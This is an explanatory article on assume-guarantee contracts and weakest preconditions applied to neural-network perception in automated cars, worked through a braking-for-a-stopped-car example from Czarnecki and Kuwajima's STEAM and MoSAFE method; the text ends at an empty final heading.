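# Interface contracts that limit hazardous errors in the components of safety-critical AI systems

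## What is an interface contract, and what is a weakest precondition?

An interface contract states what one part of a system may assume about its inputs and surroundings, and what it must guarantee about its outputs. Such contracts let separate teams build the parts independently and still know how the assembled system will behave. The idea comes from the theory of computer programming in the late 1960s.

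Engineers now apply it to safety-critical AI systems such as automated cars. These systems consist of components, which have defined inputs and outputs and pass results to one another. Some components are conventional software, which a person can read and check. Others are neural networks, which learn their behaviour from training data. A neural network that recognises objects will always make some errors, so its contract has to identify the errors that could lead to harm and limit how often they occur.

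Such an error can cause a crash even when every part of the car works as built. For example, the object detector may not be good enough for the situation. The international standard ISO 21448:2022 deals with hazards of this kind. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) argue in *STEAM & MoSAFE* that the standard lacks the concepts to precisely describe the dangerous errors, such as a sequence of missed detections that ends in a crash. Their worked example is a car that must brake for a stopped car.

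### Braking for a stopped car

A car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a car that has stopped in its lane. Four components handle the situation:

- a detector, which is a neural network, takes each frame from a camera or laser scanner and reports the distance to the object ahead;
- a tracker combines the latest reports, so that an object does not drop out of the car's records each time the detector misses it once;
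- a planner works out how hard to brake;
- the brakes carry out the planner's command.

The planner uses a formula from school physics. If v is the car's speed and d its distance from the stopped car, then the steady braking that brings the car to rest 5 metres behind the obstacle is

a = v² / (2(d − 5)).

At 15 m/s and a distance of 117.5 metres, the formula gives 225 / 225, or 1 m/s², which is gentle braking. The brakes in the example can deliver at most 8 m/s². The planner constantly recomputes the formula, so if the car has braked too little for a while, the result is higher.

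A frame in which the detector misses an object that is there is a false negative. If the tracker does not fill the gap, the planner receives no obstacle and the car stops braking. The effect depends first on how far the car is from the obstacle. Suppose the car travels for one second without braking and covers 15 metres. If it started 117.5 metres away, it now needs to brake at 1.15 m/s² instead of 1, a difference a passenger would hardly notice. Now suppose a bend hid the stopped car until it was 25 metres away. After the same lost second, 10 metres remain. The formula gives a required deceleration of 22.5 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 8, so the car hits the obstacle.

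Whether missed detections cause a crash also depends on how long they last. Czarnecki and Kuwajima ran a working automated-driving system in a detailed simulator and deleted the detector's reports of a stopped car for several consecutive frames, timed to do the most damage. They repeated each test 100 times. The automated car never crashed with 23 missed frames in a row, but it crashed in 17% of runs with 24 and in every run with 27. The system's tracker could bridge nine missed frames by itself if it had already picked up the stopped car.

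A general accuracy score doesn't measure any of this. Two detectors that each miss the object in 27 of 1,000 test frames both score 97.3%. One may miss only isolated frames, so that the tracker bridges every gap. The other may miss 27 frames in a row during an approach, which made a crash certain in the simulation. A detector with a lower score could even be safer if its errors are short and scattered.

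Misses tend to come in runs, because fog or a vehicle with an unusual shape is still there in the next frame, and a detector that fails on one image is likely to fail on the next, nearly identical one. Long runs are thus more likely than they would be if each frame carried an independent 2.7% chance of a miss, in which case 27 misses in a row would happen less than once in 10⁴² attempts. The builder of the car therefore needs a statement about the sequences of errors the detector can make in given circumstances, and the tools for deriving such a statement come from the logic of programs.

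### Preconditions and the weakest precondition

In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, proposed to reason about programs with statements in three parts. In today's notation they read {P} S {Q}: if condition P holds before program S runs, then condition Q holds when S has finished. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. (Hoare himself wrote the braces around the program.)

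The planner's formula is a program of one line. Its result is acceptable if the brakes can deliver it, so the postcondition is 0 < a ≤ 8. For a speed of 15 m/s the following triple is true:

{d ≥ 50} a := v² / (2(d − 5)) {0 < a ≤ 8}

The sign := means that the computer stores the value on the right under the name on the left. At 50 metres the value is 2.5, and at greater distances it is smaller. The triple is also true with the precondition d ≥ 30, where the value is at most 4.5. Both preconditions are sufficient, but we can't tell from either one where the danger begins.

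Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, defined the weakest precondition of a program S and a required result R, written wp(S, R), as the necessary and sufficient condition for S to be certain to finish with R true. It is the weakest, or least demanding, sufficient condition because it holds in every starting state that guarantees this outcome. For a program that stores a value in a variable, the weakest precondition is the postcondition R with the variable replaced by the expression that the program stores in it. Hoare had already used this substitution as an axiom.

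For the braking rule this gives

0 < 225 / (2(d − 5)) ≤ 8.

The left-hand inequality requires d to be more than 5. The right-hand one requires 225 ≤ 16(d − 5), so d − 5 must be at least 14.0625. The weakest precondition is therefore d ≥ 19.0625 metres. For other speeds, the same steps give d ≥ 5 + v²/16.

The weakest precondition depends heavily on the postcondition. If the postcondition had been a ≤ 8 alone, the calculation would also have admitted every distance below 5 metres, because the formula gives a negative number for those distances, and a negative number is less than 8. The condition would have been useless even though the arithmetic was correct. The figure of 8 m/s² matters just as much. On a wet road where the tyres can transmit only 4 m/s², the weakest precondition becomes d ≥ 33.125 metres.

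For a program that runs S1 and then S2, Dijkstra defined wp(S1; S2, R) as wp(S1, wp(S2, R)). This means finding the weakest precondition of S2 first, then finding what must hold before S1 to guarantee it. If the car travels for one second without braking before the planner's formula applies, that second can be written as the statement d := d − 15. The condition d ≥ 19.0625 then becomes d − 15 ≥ 19.0625, or d ≥ 34.0625. The car that first detected the obstacle at 25 metres was below this value, and the car at 117.5 metres was far above it. Tracing a crash back to the detector uses the same backward step, component by component.

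Hoare's triple describes a program's result only if the program finishes. A planner stuck in an endless loop would satisfy every such triple, because it never produces a wrong result, but the car would not brake. Dijkstra's weakest precondition requires the program to finish but sets no deadline. A braking command that arrives two seconds late is no better than none, so the conditions for a vehicle have to include time explicitly.

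### From programs to contracts

Hoare noticed early that such conditions let a programmer replace a subroutine in a large program with any other that meets the same stated criterion of correctness, and the proof of the whole program remains valid. Car makers need the same guarantee whenever they retrain a detector.

The methods of 1969 and 1975 were made for programs that run alone, with nothing else changing their data, but the components of a car run side by side. *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (Jones, 1983) extended specifications to such programs by adding rely-conditions and guarantee-conditions. A rely-condition records what a developer may assume about interference from other programs, and a guarantee-condition limits the interference that the program itself may cause. Jones wanted to keep teams from discovering only in a final check, after their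 work was finished, that they had built on a false assumption. *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs* (Pnueli, 1985) dealt with reasoning module by module in temporal logic, which expresses what holds always or eventually while a program runs. The word "contract" became familiar through Bertrand Meyer's "design by contract", a programming method in which the caller of a routine must establish its precondition, and the routine must then deliver its postcondition.

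The assumption is a necessary part of the contract. In *Open Systems in TLA*, Abadi and Lamport (1994) call a system open if it interacts with an environment that neither the system nor its builder controls, and they observe that no system works as intended if the environment is hostile enough. An automated car is an open system. Any car will crash under some combination of ice, speed and sudden obstacles, so a guarantee that it won't crash is false unless the assumption excludes those conditions.

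*Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) defines a contract as a pair (A, G) of assumptions and guarantees, which is now the standard definition in the design of computer-controlled physical systems. A and G are each a set of behaviours, where a behaviour is a complete record of how the relevant quantities change over time. An environment fits the contract if all its behaviours lie within A. A component implements the contract if, in every environment that fits, the resulting behaviours lie within G.

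When the assumption fails, the contract guarantees nothing about the component, so someone else must make sure that the assumption holds. One contract can safely replace another if it assumes no more and, wherever the old assumption holds, guarantees at least as much. Incer and colleagues call this refinement. It makes Hoare's remark about subroutines precise. For example, a retrained detector may replace the old one if it works in all the conditions in which the old one had to work and its errors stay within the old guarantee.

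For an automated car, many of the assumptions come from the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is designed to operate. If the domain includes only roads on which the tyres can transmit 8 m/s², the planner's contract may assume that figure. Some other part of the system, or the operator, must then keep the car off all other roads.

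### The basic rule

Combining contracts requires a proof rule, usually written in a notation that resembles Hoare's. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2013) defines the triple ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ as true if every system that contains the component M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies the property P. The assumption A is about what the rest of the system does over time, whereas Hoare's precondition is about the state at one moment.

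The simplest rule of assume-guarantee reasoning has two premises and a conclusion, where M1 ∥ M2 stands for the two components running together:

1. ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩

Therefore ⟨true⟩ M1 ∥ M2 ⟨P⟩.

In words, if M1 satisfies P under the assumption A, and M2 satisfies A, then the two together satisfy P. The assumption "true" is always met, so it is equivalent to no assumption. The rule holds because M2 satisfies A in any system that contains it, including M1 ∥ M2. That system contains M1 and satisfies A, so by the definition of ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩ it also satisfies P.

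In the braking example, let M1 be the tracker, the planner and the car itself, and let M2 be the detector and its sensor. P is the property that the car does not hit the stopped car. A can come from Czarnecki and Kuwajima's analysis of a simplified model, in which the approach from 15 m/s lasts at most 15 seconds at ten frames per second. Let A be "the detector misses the stopped car in at most 18 of the 150 frames". In the simplified model, that many misses cannot cause a collision, however they are distributed. (The simulated car described above had its own braking settings and stopped within 56 frames, so the numbers differ.) Then ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩ holds, and proving it does not require looking inside the neural network. The remaining step is to show that the detector satisfies A.

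Showing this without any assumption would be hopeless, because it would have to hold even when mud covers the camera. In practice, the operational design domain replaces "true" in both the premise about the detector and the conclusion. The same argument works, but the result holds only within that domain.

The rule is non-circular, so the proof that M2 satisfies A must not rely on anything that M1 guarantees. This restriction matters for a car, because the planner's braking affects what the camera records next. Circular rules, in which each component relies on the other, are sound only under further conditions.

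### Why one wants the weakest assumption

The rule leaves the choice of A open. If A is too permissive, ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩ is false and the proof fails. If A is too strict, the proof succeeds but A rules out good detectors.

The assumption "at most 18 misses" is too strict in this way. A detector that finds the stopped car in the first frame and then alternates between missing and finding it misses 75 of 150 frames. But a tracker that bridges single misses would never lose the object, so the planner would always receive the right distance and the approaching car would stop where it should. The assumption excludes this detector even though the approaching car would be safe with it.

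The weakest assumption avoids both faults. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu define it by two properties:

- it is safe, meaning that M1 satisfies P in every environment that meets the assumption;
- it is permissive, meaning that every environment in which M1 satisfies P meets the assumption.

M1 and an environment E together satisfy P if and only if E meets the weakest assumption. The weakest assumption constrains behaviour over time, much as Dijkstra's weakest precondition constrains the starting state, and in both cases "weakest" means allowing the largest set that is still safe. An engineer who uses the weakest assumption to select a detector will not reject any detector that would have been safe.

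A second advantage of the weakest assumption is that a failed test reveals a real problem. If a detector violates this assumption, the car with that detector can violate P. When a detector violates a stricter assumption, the engineers can't yet tell whether the car is dangerous or the assumption was stricter than necessary.

For components with a finite number of states, the weakest assumption always exists, and an algorithm can construct it. Which assumption is weakest depends on the quantities it may mention. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues prove that an assumption which refers only to a network's estimates can never be more permissive than one which may also refer to the true state of the vehicle. In the worst case, the estimates-only assumption admits no network. This matters in practice because a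 false negative is a disagreement between the network's estimate and the true state. Test engineers can count false negatives using labelled recordings, but a monitor in a moving car cannot, because it has only the estimates.

The weakest assumption may also be too complicated to be useful. Czarnecki and Kuwajima found it difficult to write down exactly which sequences of detector misses even a simple tracker fails to correct, so they used the plain count instead. The count is easy to state and test, but some harmless detectors fail it.

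### Safe inputs and harmful errors

Dijkstra's weakest precondition describes the safe cases, here the distances d ≥ 19.0625, from which the planner's formula gives a result that the brakes can deliver. In their work on driving, Czarnecki and Kuwajima instead start from a hazardous behaviour pattern, which is a set of deviations in the car's behaviour, described by size and timing, that can lead to a crash in a given scenario. In the example, the pattern is no braking for 19 or more of the 150 time steps. They then look for the sequences of errors at a component's output that cause this behaviour, and call the set of these sequences a hazardous error pattern. They also use the term "weakest precondition" for this step, although they are computing a precondition for failure.

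This difference between the two literatures reverses the direction in which a set can safely be simplified. A set of safe inputs can be made smaller, since this only discards harmless inputs, but a set of harmful error sequences can only be made larger, so that it still contains every hazardous case. The larger set is called an over-approximation, and it may also contain harmless cases. For example, "19 or more misses out of 150" is an over-approximation whose harmless cases include the detector that misses every other frame.

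If a program always finishes and its starting state fixes its outcome, the weakest preconditions for "collision" and "no collision" are complements, so either one can be used to find the hazardous set. This is no longer true when chance plays a part. In the simulation, 24 missed frames led to a crash in 17 runs out of 100. Dijkstra's weakest precondition for "collision" would leave this sequence out, because it includes only sequences that are certain to end in a crash. For safety, the hazardous set has to include every sequence that can lead to a crash, which means everything outside the weakest precondition for "no collision". The problem does not arise in Czarnecki and Kuwajima's simplified model, which assumes perfect measurement of speed and distance, but it does on a real road.

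### Why the contract for a neural network limits a rate

The last obstacle is proving the premise that the detector satisfies A. Engineers can write a precise model of the tracker and the planner and check the software against it, but they cannot do this for a neural network. Its input is an image with a vast number of possible values, nobody has a formal specification of what a car looks like, and reading the network's parameters does not reveal its logic. Păsăreanu and colleagues studied a network that estimates the state of a taxiing aircraft from camera images so that a separate controller can steer it. They conclude that formally checking such a premise is infeasible because the network is complex and because the camera and the random conditions outside are difficult to model.

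Testing cannot prove that a detector will never miss a stopped car for three seconds, however many approaches it has handled well. A contract for a neural network should therefore limit how often a harmful sequence may occur, rather than rule it out entirely.

Let H be the hazardous error pattern for a given scenario, and let ε be the highest probability with which the detector may produce a sequence from H in that scenario. If H contains every sequence of misses that can lead to a collision, then

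P(collision caused by missed detections) ≤ P(the detector's errors fall in H) ≤ ε.

The inequality on the left comes from the backward analysis of the conventional components. The one on the right is a claim about the neural network, which engineers support with test data. If they replace H with a simpler set that contains it, the probability of falling in the set cannot go down, so a limit on the larger set's probability also applies to H. The rule from the previous pages still holds in this form, but with a weaker conclusion. Engineers can no longer conclude that the car will not hit the stopped car, only that missed detections will cause this no more often than the limit allows. Collisions caused by other errors, such as a wrong speed measurement, need separate limits.

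This kind of limit, called an error limit, is the highest rate at which a hazardous error pattern may occur under stated conditions. A single counterexample would disprove the tracker's or the planner's guarantee that something never happens, but one long run of misses does not disprove an error limit, and a thousand good approaches do not prove it, because it is a rate.

The limit and the evidence for it become part of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in stated conditions. If tests show that the detector exceeds its limit, the argument fails at that point, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima list three ways to repair it. The developers can improve the detector, make later components more tolerant of its errors (for example, with larger safety margins), or narrow the operational design domain so that the car no longer drives in conditions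 where the detector misses too much.

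## How is a crash traced back to the errors that could cause it?

A limit on the detector's errors protects the car only if the hazardous error pattern H contains every sequence of misses that can cause a collision. Czarnecki and Kuwajima derive H by working backwards from the crash, first through the motion of the car and then through the planner and the tracker to the detector. They describe errors that last or recur over time with the vocabulary of STEAM, the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model, and find the dangerous ones with a procedure called MoSAFE, short for Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors.

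### The standard behind the method

ISO 21448 covers "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns cars that are dangerous although nothing in them has broken. The cause may be an insufficient specification, such as a detection range that is too short for the roads in the operational design domain, or insufficient performance, such as a detector that misses too many obstacles. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise when a system departs from its specified behaviour.

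A weakness in the detector has no effect until the car meets conditions that expose it, such as fog or an unusual-looking vehicle. ISO 21448 calls these triggering conditions. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2025) defines a triggering condition as a specific condition in a scenario that sets off a system reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. In the running example, the hazardous behaviour is a lack of braking. It leads to harm only if an obstacle blocks the lane, and even then the car ahead may drive off in time.

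Under the standard, engineers identify hazardous behaviours and rate their severity, exposure and controllability, which is the chance that a driver or another road user can still prevent the harm. They also set acceptance criteria, such as a maximum crash rate. Then they look for causes inside the system. If the estimated risk is too high, they change the system and repeat the analysis. Otherwise they test the known dangerous scenarios, search for unknown ones and, after release, watch for new problems on the road.

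According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, the standard suggests analysing the system's architecture to find the causes but offers no concrete method for doing so. It also gives little detailed guidance on rating severity. MoSAFE provides a procedure for both.

### Errors that last

ISO 26262 defines an error as a discrepancy between a value and its true or correct counterpart, which describes a single moment. STEAM extends this over time with error sequences, each of which contains all the errors at one component's output during a scenario. A hazardous error pattern is a set of such sequences, such as all those in which the detector misses the car ahead for more than two seconds in total, whether in one stretch or several. A sequence of detector errors can cause a sequence of tracker errors, which in turn causes planning errors, so each of these components needs its own pattern.

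Perception errors are the easiest to define because an object is either there or not. Other components have no such ground truth. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example, a component that predicts the paths of other vehicles makes an error if it excludes a plausible turn.

STEAM also sorts the conditions of a scenario by what they influence. The presence of an obstacle changes the camera image and also makes a lack of braking dangerous. The obstacle's colour changes only the image. The grip of the road does not change the image, but it affects whether late braking still succeeds. This sorting saves work because engineers who study how long a car can go without braking need to model the obstacle and the grip, but can leave the obstacle's colour and fog for the later analysis of the detector.

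### How long can the car go without braking?

At vehicle level, the analysis starts with a list of ways the car's behaviour can deviate from what the designers intended. Engineers can draw up this list with HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), a technique from the chemical industry that uses guide words such as "no", "less" and "more". For braking, "no" could mean an interruption, "less" could mean braking that is too weak, and "more" could mean sudden hard braking, after which the vehicle behind may run into the car.

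In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) adapted the technique to camera-based perception. They point out that the car's decision-making component has no independent source for checking the picture of the world it receives, so a correct decision algorithm can still produce dangerous behaviour. Guide words help engineers think of possible deviations, but engineers need a model of the car's motion to work out how many seconds of missing braking cause a crash.

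Czarnecki and Kuwajima's model contains only the car's position and speed, the position of the stopped car, and the planner's rules. Comfortable braking at 1 m/s² brings a car from 15 m/s to rest in 15² / 2 = 112.5 metres. With the 5 metres that should remain between the two cars, the approach therefore begins at 117.5 metres. The planner computes the required braking a = v² / (2(d − 5)) and applies these rules:

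- If the required braking is below 1 m/s², the car does not brake, and it accelerates at 1 m/s² if it is travelling slower than 15 m/s.
- If the required braking lies between 1 and 8 m/s², the car brakes by that amount.
- If the required braking is higher, or if the car is still moving within 5 metres of the obstacle, the car brakes at 8 m/s².

When no errors occur, the modelled car brakes at a constant 1 m/s² and stops where it should. The question is how much the car can deviate from this intended behaviour and still be safe.

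The model includes a switch that overrides the planner in chosen time steps of 0.1 seconds. While the switch is on, the car behaves as it would on an empty road, accelerating whenever it is below 15 m/s. In one example, Czarnecki and Kuwajima interrupt the braking twice, for 1.9 and 2.1 seconds. After the first interruption, the car needs to brake at 2 m/s² instead of 1 m/s². After the second, even 8 m/s² is not enough, and the car hits the obstacle at 6 m/s.

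Interruptions can vary in number, timing and length, so checking every combination would be impractical. The analysis relies on a theorem, stated without proof, that a single interruption can always replace several and lead to a higher impact speed. A single 2.39-second interruption at the worst moment is enough to cause a 6 m/s impact, compared with 4 seconds for the same impact in the example with two interruptions.

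They also leave out the calculation of the shortest interruption that can cause contact, but it takes only a few lines. Let v be the car's speed when the interruption starts and τ the length of the interruption. Until then the car has braked comfortably, so it is v²/2 + 5 metres from the obstacle. During the interruption it covers vτ + τ²/2 metres and reaches the speed v + τ. Braking from that speed at 8 m/s² takes (v + τ)²/16 metres. The car just touches the obstacle if

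v²/2 + 5 = vτ + τ²/2 + (v + τ)²/16.

Multiplying by 16 and collecting terms gives 7v² − 18vτ − 9τ² + 80 = 0. The smallest τ for which this equation has a solution is √35/3 ≈ 1.97 seconds, at v = 9τ/7 ≈ 2.5 m/s. This agrees with the figure in the paper.

The worst moment therefore comes late, when the car has slowed to about 9 km/h (2.5 m/s) and is 8.2 metres from the obstacle. In the next 1.97 seconds it speeds up to 4.5 m/s and ends up 1.3 metres from the obstacle, which is exactly the distance it needs to brake. Much of the danger comes from the acceleration. If the car only held its speed during the interruption, the same calculation would give 2.96 seconds instead of 1.97.

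Longer interruptions can lead to harder impacts. Czarnecki and Kuwajima combine the model with crash statistics for belted front-seat occupants to assign each interruption the worst severity class it could cause, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries):

| Worst severity class | Impact speed (m/s) | Total interruption (s) |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | 0 to 5.3 | 1.97 to 2.29 |
| S1 | above 5.3, up to 7.8 | above 2.29, up to 2.76 |
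| S2 | above 7.8, up to 10.3 | above 2.76, up to 3.57 |
| S3 | above 10.3, up to 15 | above 3.57, up to 7.83 |

The last figure, 7.83 seconds, is the time the car takes to cover the whole 117.5 metres without braking. The classes are conservative because the table uses the impact speed in place of the change in the occupants' own speed. Injury depends on how abruptly the occupants' speed changes, and the change is only about half the impact speed when the two cars have the same mass.

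The table's boundary of 3.57 seconds for an impact at 10.3 m/s looks wrong. The equations of motion give 3.37 seconds for an interruption that starts at 6.9 m/s, 29 metres from the obstacle, although they reproduce the table's values of 1.97, 2.29 and 2.76 seconds. A limit for the most severe crashes based on the printed value would therefore be slightly too lenient. The discrepancy does not affect the threshold for any contact, which the rest of the example uses.

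An interruption can now be written as a set ρ of time steps in which the car fails to brake. The approach lasts at most 15 seconds, or 150 steps, and 1.97 seconds contain 19 full steps. The hazardous behaviour pattern is

P = { ρ ⊆ {1, …, 150} : |ρ| ≥ 19 },

where |ρ| is the number of steps in ρ. If the car fails to brake in fewer than 19 steps, the interruption cannot cause a collision in the model.

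The converse is false. Suppose the car does not brake for the first four seconds of the approach. It covers 60 metres, after which the formula gives a required deceleration of 225 / (2 × 52.5), or 2.1 m/s², and the car stops without difficulty. Yet these 40 steps fall in P and, according to the table, even in the pattern for the most severe crashes. Because the pattern ignores timing, it treats every interruption as if it came at the worst moment.

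### Backwards through the planner and the tracker

The next task is to find the errors at each component's output that make the car behave as in P. Czarnecki and Kuwajima define the weakest precondition pattern of P at a given point in the system as the set of all error sequences at that point which make the car brake, or fail to brake, as it would under an interruption from P. In symbols,

wpp(P) = { ρ : B(ρ) ⊆ B(P) },

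where ρ is now the set of time steps with an error at that point, B(ρ) is the set of braking behaviours that these errors can produce, and B(P) is the set that the interruptions in P produce. The pattern is "weakest" because it contains all such error sequences.

When the tracker has no object to report, it sends the planner the sensor's maximum range. This range is greater than 117.5 metres, so the required braking is less than 1 m/s² and the planner's first rule applies. The car keeps its speed or accelerates, as the switch in the model made it do. Each step in which the tracker misses the stopped car therefore produces one step without braking, so the weakest precondition pattern at the planner's input is P itself, meaning 19 or more misses in 150 steps. The result holds for a planner that receives exact speeds and distances and reacts without delay.

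The tracker complicates the analysis because it retains an object through a fixed number c of consecutive missed frames and drops it only if the misses continue. If c is 9, a run of 27 missed frames after a detection leaves the planner without the obstacle for 18 steps. With ten separate runs of nine misses, 90 in all, the planner receives the obstacle at every step.

For this idealised tracker, one could still write down the exact condition by adding up, over all runs, the frames by which each run exceeds c. A tracker in a real car generally uses an estimator such as a Kalman filter, which predicts where each object should be and corrects the prediction with every new detection, and its exact condition can be much harder to state. As mentioned above, Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore use a simpler set, based on the plain count of misses. Two observations justify it:

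- The tracker may remove misses, but it never adds any. To leave the planner without an obstacle for 19 steps, the detector must therefore miss the car in at least 19 frames.
- If the detector misses the stopped car from the very first frame, the tracker has nothing to keep alive, so all of the misses reach the planner. In that case 19 detector misses are enough, and a higher threshold would be unsafe.

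The simpler set at the detector's output is therefore again "19 or more misses in 150 frames". This pattern was equivalent to the interruptions in P at the planner's input, but at the detector's output it is only a necessary condition for them, because the tracker repairs many sequences that contain 19 or more misses.

A diagram based on the fault tree, a standard engineering tool that links a system failure to the faults that can produce it, shows this difference. One kind of arrow stands for causation and runs from the tracker's misses to the failure to brake. Another stands for logical implication and links the exact set of detector errors to the larger, simpler one. Earlier fault trees derived from weakest preconditions had single faults as entries, such as a defective line of code, whereas the entries in this diagram are patterns over time.

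### Why the hazardous set may only grow

A simplification that shrinks the set can exclude errors that lead to a crash. Suppose an engineer finds the count of 19 steps too strict and limits only unbroken gaps of 2.5 seconds or more at the planner's input, because a single long gap is the worst case for a given total. The tests would then miss the example with interruptions of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds, which ends in a collision at 6 m/s, since neither interruption lasts 2.5 seconds. The system could produce this pattern frequently and still meet its limit.

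Simplifying the set by enlarging it only makes the requirement stricter, and engineers can do this at several components in turn without losing the guarantee. If P is contained in a larger pattern Q, then wpp(P) is contained in wpp(Q), so a set that is large enough at the planner leads to sets that are large enough at the tracker and the detector.

All of this depends on the tracker never adding misses, but in some systems it effectively does. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports tests in which the vehicle ahead on a highway disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as newly detected. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision.

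A delay of this kind can invalidate the rule of 19 misses. Suppose a tracker bridges only one missed frame and, after losing an object, ignores the first three new detections of it. Two missed frames in a row then cause four steps without braking. Nine such pairs contain 18 missed frames, which the rule allows, but they cause 36 steps without braking.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe how to include reaction time by lengthening each interruption in the model. The theorem about single interruptions may then fail as well, because splitting one long interruption into several short ones adds several delays, and the short ones could be worse. An engineer who wants to use the rule for a different tracker has to check both points first.

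*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses the stopped-car scenario, with a tracker that loses the car after nine consecutive misses and a crash after five more. For monitoring the detector, however, it counts even a single miss as hazardous if the missed car lies within a marked region of the image. The resulting set of hazardous errors is on the safe side because it contains every run of 14 misses in that region, but it also contains all the isolated misses that the tracker would bridge. Judging a detector by this set is therefore much stricter than the scenario requires.

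### The check against a working driving system

The derivation depends on the model's accuracy, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima compared the model with WISE-ADS, the automated-driving system in the simulation described earlier. WISE-ADS uses a neural network to detect objects in laser-scanner data, a Kalman-filter tracker and conventional planning software. The simulator models the research car, a 2015 Lincoln MKZ, in detail. In earlier experiments, braking in the simulator closely resembled the real car's braking on a test track.

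They first adjusted the model to the system by giving it the car's braking and acceleration limits and reaction times. The adjusted model predicted that seven or fewer missed frames would be safe at any point in the approach. The tracker could bridge another nine once the detector had found the stopped car, so the predicted safe limit for the test was 16 missed frames.

The simulated car did better than that. It never crashed with 23 missed frames and began to crash only at 24. The difference arises mainly because the model assumes the car accelerates as hard as it can during an interruption, while the simulated car picked up speed more slowly. In the simple example, the shortest dangerous interruption rises from 1.97 to 2.96 seconds if the car holds its speed instead of accelerating.

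The prediction therefore errs on the safe side. But the two thresholds rest on different kinds of evidence. The threshold of 16 is derived from the model and applies to any timing of the misses, provided the model's assumptions hold. The threshold of 23 comes from 100 simulated runs, all with the timing that the model had identified as the worst. Even if each run had a 3% chance of a crash, about one in twenty sets of 100 runs would have no crashes.

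Czarnecki and Kuwajima nevertheless use the simulated threshold in their safety case. They propose to limit the probability that the detector misses the car in 24 or more of 56 consecutive frames. The undisturbed car takes 56 frames to stop. A more cautious engineer could set the threshold at 17, but this would rule out some detectors that the simulated car would have tolerated.

The tests included only unbroken runs of misses, but the proposed limit also covers scattered misses. For these, the authors rely on the theorem that one long gap is worse than several short ones with the same total length.

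This division of labour reduces the computing time needed for the check. The 500 runs took seven and a half hours on one desktop computer. Without the model, the team would have had to try random error sequences and would probably have needed orders of magnitude more runs for a similar result. Simulation runs the actual software, so it can expose mistakes in the model, but it samples individual cases, while the model covers all the interruptions it can represent.

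The comparison does not show how well the simulator matches real driving in the moments that matter. Wagner, Carlson and Dwyer (2025) address this question in *The Sotif Meta-Algorithm* with a related method, which they updated after applying it to the deployment of commercial automated vehicles. Their method also uses fault trees with probabilities, and it adds statistical tests of whether safety metrics differ between simulation and reality.

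### Other scenarios and other errors

Czarnecki and Kuwajima modelled six scenarios. In three, the car interrupts its braking for a stationary object, a slower vehicle that merges in front, or a vehicle ahead that stops hard. In two, it accelerates unintentionally while waiting behind a stopped vehicle or following a moving one. In the sixth, it fails to yield at a junction with a stop sign. Some scenarios required error patterns other than a total count, such as a number of consecutive errors anywhere in the scenario or at its start. They compared only the model for interrupted braking with the simulator, and they left steering errors to future research.

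Braking too weakly is far less dangerous than ceasing to brake. If the car always brakes with 14% less force than the formula requires, it overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres. Even braking with half the required force uses up less than 2 metres of the 5-metre gap. The planner corrects for weak braking by constantly recomputing the required force, but it cannot do so while the obstacle is missing from its input.

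False detections can cause the opposite problem, braking for an obstacle that is not there, and their duration also matters. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores errors in recorded traffic by the braking they would require. A false object that required only 1.46 m/s² but persisted for 24 frames scored 17.5 m/s, while another that required 6.4 m/s² but lasted three frames scored 9.5 m/s. The scores help find errors to inspect more closely, but the paper cautions that no single score proves an error critical to safety. A hazardous error pattern gives stronger evidence that an error is critical, because its threshold comes from a calculated collision.

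A component can also receive two wrong inputs at once. The planner needs the car's own speed as well as the distance to the obstacle, and it brakes too gently if the speed estimate is too low. The required braking is proportional to the square of the speed, so a speed reading that is 7% too low weakens the braking by about 14%, and one that is 29% too low halves it.

Let F be the event that the tracker's misses fall in their hazardous pattern, and S the event that the speed estimate is too low by more than a chosen tolerance. Dangerous braking can result from F without S, from S without F, or from both together. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give each case its own branch in the fault tree. In their system the two kinds of error are independent, so the probability of dangerous braking is

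P(F)(1 − P(S)) + (1 − P(F))P(S) + P(F)P(S) = P(F) + P(S) − P(F)P(S).

If each event has a probability of one in 10,000, the last term is one in 100 million, and engineers can drop it. This leaves the sum P(F) + P(S), with a separate limit for each input. The sum is a safe upper bound even if the errors are related, because the probability that at least one of two events occurs never exceeds the sum of their probabilities.

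The two limits still depend on each other in one respect. A speed reading that is slightly low but within the tolerance uses up some of the car's margin, so the number of tolerable misses must be calculated assuming the worst speed error the tolerance allows.

Redundant sensors need different treatment. If a car has both a camera and a laser scanner, the danger may be that both miss the obstacle at the same time. Multiplying their individual probabilities of missing it gives the wrong result when a common cause, such as heavy fog, affects both sensors. One proposed pattern for such cases covers both inputs together.

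Other lines of work also use fault trees to link system failures to learnt components. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) contains one for an emergency-braking system that has to recognise a particular sign with a camera. The tree includes two mutually exclusive errors: the system confirms a sign that is not there, or it fails to confirm one that is. The authors assume, among other things, that the camera works, that nothing else in view resembles the sign, and that the images arrive uncorrupted and in the right order. Each assumption removes a branch from the tree and has to be supported by evidence from elsewhere.

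### Where the derivation stops

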